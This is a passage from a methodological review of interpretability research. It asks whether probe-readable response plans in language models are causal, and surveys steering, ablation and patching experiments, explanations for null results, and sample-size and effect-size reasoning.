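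The table applies the checks to one experiment for each target.

| Experiment | Natural-scale edit | Ablation in unedited runs | Consequence of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length.** Merzouk and colleagues steer the length of mathematics answers. | Lacking. They add a fixed amount at every token, without matching it to natural differences. | Lacking, though they name it as a way to test reliance. | Lacking. The results don't show whether short answers are concise or cut off. |
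| **Format.** Stolfo and colleagues impose formats such as highlighting. | Partial. They move each state to the average value along the vector under a written instruction, but do so at every token. | Lacking. | Lacking. The program checks only whether the format appears. |
| **Answer.** Cox and colleagues reverse yes/no answers. | Lacking. Their weakest edit is twice the average difference between the two answers. | Lacking. | Partial. Some of the reasoning changes to support the new answer, but the steering is still active when the model gives it. |

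Two experiments from earlier sections do better. Jalal-Kamali's ablation reduced the number of clarifying questions in otherwise unedited runs. Hanna and Ameisen's work on "an accountant" includes an ablation and examines a consequence of the plan, the choice of article. Their fivefold boost is not a natural-scale edit, but swapping in the features from a sentence that calls for a different noun would be close to one.

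## Reading an intervention that fails

When an edit leaves the response unchanged, the model may not use the information the researchers tried to change, or it may have a plan that the edit missed. Researchers need further experiments to distinguish these explanations, and the number depends on what the failed edit has already ruled out.

### Predicting a story's animal and failing to change it

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict six features of a response before the model had produced them. They used four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base models.

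| Feature | What the model had to do | Accuracy of random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Answer an ordinary request | – |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem in numbered steps | – |
| Animal | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal | 25 |
| Chosen option | Explain briefly, then pick one of five options | 20 |
| Whether the answer is correct | Analyse a hard question, then pick an option | 50 |
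| Whether the model judges a statement correctly | Discuss the statement, then support it or express doubt | 50 |

The probes beat guessing on the last four features. For length and number of steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the real values in the instruction-tuned models and more weakly in the base models. Most of these results held, with lower accuracy, on a second dataset for each task. Dong and colleagues treat any prediction that beats a trivial baseline as response planning, but they leave open whether the probed representations influence what the model writes.

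Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a predictor that sees only the words of the prompt could also beat it. Some of the predictions may also rely on text that the model had already written. To get more examples, Dong and colleagues cut responses off at random points before the word that revealed what was being predicted, and added the hidden states from those points to the data.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the real lengths, and most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. Dong and colleagues infer that the models plan more than they can report. But a probe would also outperform the models' own estimates if it read a correlate of length that the models never use.

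The animal task is the easiest of the six to test by intervention, because the outcome is one word. In the story test described earlier, Hanna and Ameisen could read the animal from the state at the last token of the prompt, but replacing that state usually left the animal unchanged.

This failure is more informative than most because copying the whole state in every layer rules out a badly chosen direction, too small an edit and a wrong layer. Other tokens could still hold the choice. In Dong and colleagues' prompt, the instruction to introduce an animal comes after the story's first sentence and has the same wording for every story, so researchers could replace the states at all the instruction's tokens at once. If the donor's animal then appeared, the model would have stored its choice across the instruction. If it didn't, the model probably gets the animal from the story's first sentence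 while it writes.

Even a successful edit would have met only the condition for forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the words before the animal don't have to suit a particular one, since a sentence that begins "As she strolled through the park, she noticed" can continue with almost any animal. There are exceptions, such as the "chatty parrot" in one of Dong and colleagues' examples, but there only the word immediately before the noun is specific to the animal.

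### Events that a reader could also predict

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* compares its probes with a stricter baseline. Four models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". An AI annotator found about 12 main events per story and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship, the outside world, or more than one of these. The probes then used the hidden state at the end of one event to predict the labels of later events.

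The researchers scored the probes by average precision, which is 1 if a probe ranks every event with a label above every event without it. A constant guess scores the share of events that have the label. For the next event, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.75 depending on the model, which was 0.19 to 0.28 higher than constant guessing. In every model, the probes continued to beat constant guessing up to at least four events ahead.

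The stricter baseline was a pair of predictors that used only the text of the story so far, converted into vectors by a separate model. For the next event, probes on the hidden states outperformed the better of the two by 0.04 to 0.09. For the second event onwards, they never reliably outperformed both. Much of what a probe finds about distant events may therefore be what an attentive reader would also expect, such as a reconciliation after a quarrel. The model can infer this again from the text, so editing one hidden state might have no lasting effect even though the probe works.

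The steering results show how much a null result can depend on steering strength. The researchers measured strength in units of the states' ordinary standard deviation along the probe direction. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of relationship events in a pilot with 30 stories per condition.

| Strength (standard deviations) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
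| OLMo, towards relationship events | +1 | 0 | +12 | +8 | +13 | +31 |
| OLMo, away from them | −3 | −1 | −5 | −9 | −26 | −33 |
| Gemma, towards relationship events | −1 | +3 | 0 | −12 | −24 | −26 |
| Gemma, away from them | −2 | 0 | +2 | −14 | −24 | −26 |

Testing only up to a strength of 2 would have given a null result in both models. In OLMo, steering worked reliably in both directions only at strengths of 16 and 32, far outside the range of a natural-scale edit. The larger experiment with 100 stories confirmed the effect at a strength of 32, with changes of +26 and −33 points. But a random direction of the same size also lowered the share, so part of the 33-point fall was not specific to the probe direction.

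Steering had no clear effect on Gemma at strength 4 and broke its text at strength 8, where 22 of the 30 stories degenerated under positive steering and 29 under negative steering. At 16 and 32, no story contained any events, so the falls of 24 and 26 points are the whole original share dropping to zero. This failure doesn't show whether Gemma uses the information, because strengths between 4 and 8, another layer or a difference of means might have worked.

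### Seven directions that did not improve success

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studies a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A probe read the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic problems, using only attempts in which it had not yet stated an answer. The probe ranked an attempt that would succeed above one that would fail 76 per cent of the time. On a second set of problems, it also picked the better of two attempts at the same problem 74 per cent of the time, so it was not just detecting easy problems.

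The researcher then tried to raise the model's success by steering. The seven directions were:

- a probe's weights
- the difference of means between successful and unsuccessful answers
- the probe direction rescaled to suit the size of the hidden states
- the gradient of a probe's score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest
- the outputs of three small trained networks, one derived from a classifier, one trained to raise the score of the correct answer, and one trained by reinforcement learning.

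The steering code worked. Its effects grew with steering strength, reached the output and lasted for about 32 tokens. But no direction consistently improved success.

The failure is weak evidence that the model ignores the information, mainly because the tests were small. The network trained by reinforcement learning had one of the larger tests, with four answers to each of 12 problems. The network's success rate corresponds to 23 correct answers out of 48, compared with 22 for a random direction and 21 without steering. If the answers are independent, the uncertainty in such a difference is about 20 percentage points either way, so even a large improvement could have gone unnoticed.

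The edits were also tiny. At the highest strength, the unscaled directions changed each number in the hidden state by about 0.0003 on average. The rescaled direction, which was roughly 50 times as strong, failed too, but the researcher tested it on only six problems.

The place and the direction may also have been wrong. The researcher added the vectors at the last token of the prompt, while the probe used states from the reasoning. The directions also came from older probes, not from the one that predicted success before the model stated an answer. That probe's direction remains untested. It may only correlate with success, since a separate language model that read the same 48 tokens of text predicted success about as well on the second set of problems.

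### Readable early in training, but not shown to be causal

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asks at what point in training a readable direction starts to influence the output. The experiment used six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight snapshots of each taken during training. Each model had to give single-token answers in four kinds of simple task.

After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, probes could already read the target almost perfectly in every model. The answer scores of the three largest models were then barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the probes may have been picking up something about the wording of the prompts. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, steering along the probe direction had no more effect than steering along random directions. It made the answers significantly worse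 in four others and better in one, but that improvement was gone by the next snapshot. Chance alone would produce about two significant results among 48.

Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The claim that they become readable is well supported, but the experiment doesn't show that they ever become causal, because steering had no significant effect in any model at the end of training.

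The null result is also hard to interpret, because even the control edits did very little. On average, steering along the probe direction changed the difference between the correct answer's score and its best rival's by at most 0.016, which changes the odds between them by 1.6 per cent. In the two largest models, random edits typically changed this difference by about 0.03. Edits that barely affect the output in any direction can't show that the model doesn't use one particular direction. Xun reports that the results stayed flat across a range of steering strengths, but does not state them.

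The fully trained 2.8-billion-parameter model would be a good one to study further. Its answer scores separate right from wrong almost perfectly, so it must be using relevant information somewhere. Researchers could replace its whole state at the steered location with the state from a prompt that calls for the other answer. If the answer changed, the location would matter, and the steering must have used the wrong direction or too little strength. If the answer stayed the same, they would have to look for the information elsewhere.

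### Explanations of a null result

The same reasoning extends to the other ways in which an edit can fail:

| Explanation | What researchers would find | Follow-up that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| **Unused correlate.** The model doesn't use the information. | Edits fail wherever the probe succeeds, even in combination. | Ablate the information everywhere the probe can read it. The response should stay the same. |
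| **Wrong direction.** The edit changes something else in the state. | The whole state matters, but this direction doesn't. | Replace the whole state at the same place. |
| **Wrong position.** The plan is at another token or layer. | The edit works elsewhere. | Repeat the whole-state replacement at each token and layer. |
| **Too small an edit.** | The effect appears at higher strengths, before the text breaks down. | Keep the direction and raise the strength in small steps. |
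| **Redundant copies.** Another token holds the same plan. | Each edit fails alone, but they work together. | Edit several tokens at once. |
| **Compensation.** Later layers restore the old value. | A probe reads the new value just after the edit and the old one a few layers later. | Repeat the edit in every later layer at that token. |
| **Bypass.** The model works out the feature from the prompt again. | Editing every token after the source word fails, but editing the source word works. | Stop later tokens from attending to the source word, with and without the edit. |

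Replacing the whole state is usually the best first step because it tests for both a wrong direction and too small an edit. If it fails in a single layer, researchers can extend it to every layer at that token, which also prevents compensation there. They can then replace the states at more tokens. But replacing them at every token of the prompt in effect gives the model a different prompt, so a change in the response no longer shows where the plan was.

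Testing for a bypass takes four runs. Suppose a prompt asks a model to explain "briefly" how a kettle works, and editing the model's state at the end of the prompt towards long answers has no effect. Researchers would run the model with and without the edit, first with attention from the response to "briefly" intact and then with it blocked. If blocking attention alone lengthens the answer, the model was using the word directly while it wrote. If the answer lengthens only when researchers also make the edit, the state at the end of the prompt holds a usable copy of the instruction, which the word itself normally overrides or backs up. Maar and colleagues found a similar arrangement for rhymes in Gemma 3 27B.

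No single follow-up can show that a model doesn't use a correlate, because that conclusion is reached by ruling out the other explanations for the failed intervention. Its strength therefore depends on how thoroughly those alternatives have been investigated.

### What makes a null informative

A null result is stronger evidence if the same method succeeds elsewhere, as it did at the rhyme word in Ma and Rui's couplets. To test for length, researchers could take prompts that ask for "100 words" or "500 words" and swap the model's internal states at the number between them. If this changes the length of the response but the same swap at the end of the prompt does not, they know that the method can change length in that model.

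Researchers also need to confirm that the edit changed the value that the probe reads, preferably by using a second probe trained on a later layer or token. Using the same probe at the edited layer is not enough, because adding αv to a state changes a linear probe's score by α(w·v), where w is the probe's weight vector, even if the edit has no effect on the rest of the model. If the second probe still predicts the original length, the edit's effect did not reach that later layer or token. If it predicts the new length but the answer's length doesn't change, the information that the probes read is probably not what sets the length.

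Researchers should test strengths from within natural variation up to the point where the text begins to break down, in steps small enough to find any useful range in between. If they find none, as with Gemma at the strengths tested, they should report the test as inconclusive.

A test with fewer responses can miss a larger effect. If an edit changes none of 50 answers, the true rate of change could still be almost 6 per cent. In a larger experiment, the looped-model study trained the model to associate a fixed direction with correct answers, then added that direction while the model answered 90 new questions four times each. The success rate rose by 0.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval −3.6 to +5.0). This makes a gain of 10 points unlikely, but the test on 12 problems was too small to show this.

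For a patch, the most useful figure is the share of the difference between the two runs that the edit transfers:

f = (L_edited − L_original) / (L_donor − L_original)

Here L is the average length of the answers. If the original answers average 150 words, the donor's 900 and the edited ones 170, then f is 20/750, or about 0.03. If the interval around f runs from 0 to 0.07, the patched state transfers at most a small part of the difference in length. If it runs from −0.4 to 0.5, the state could still account for half of the difference, and the researchers need more data.
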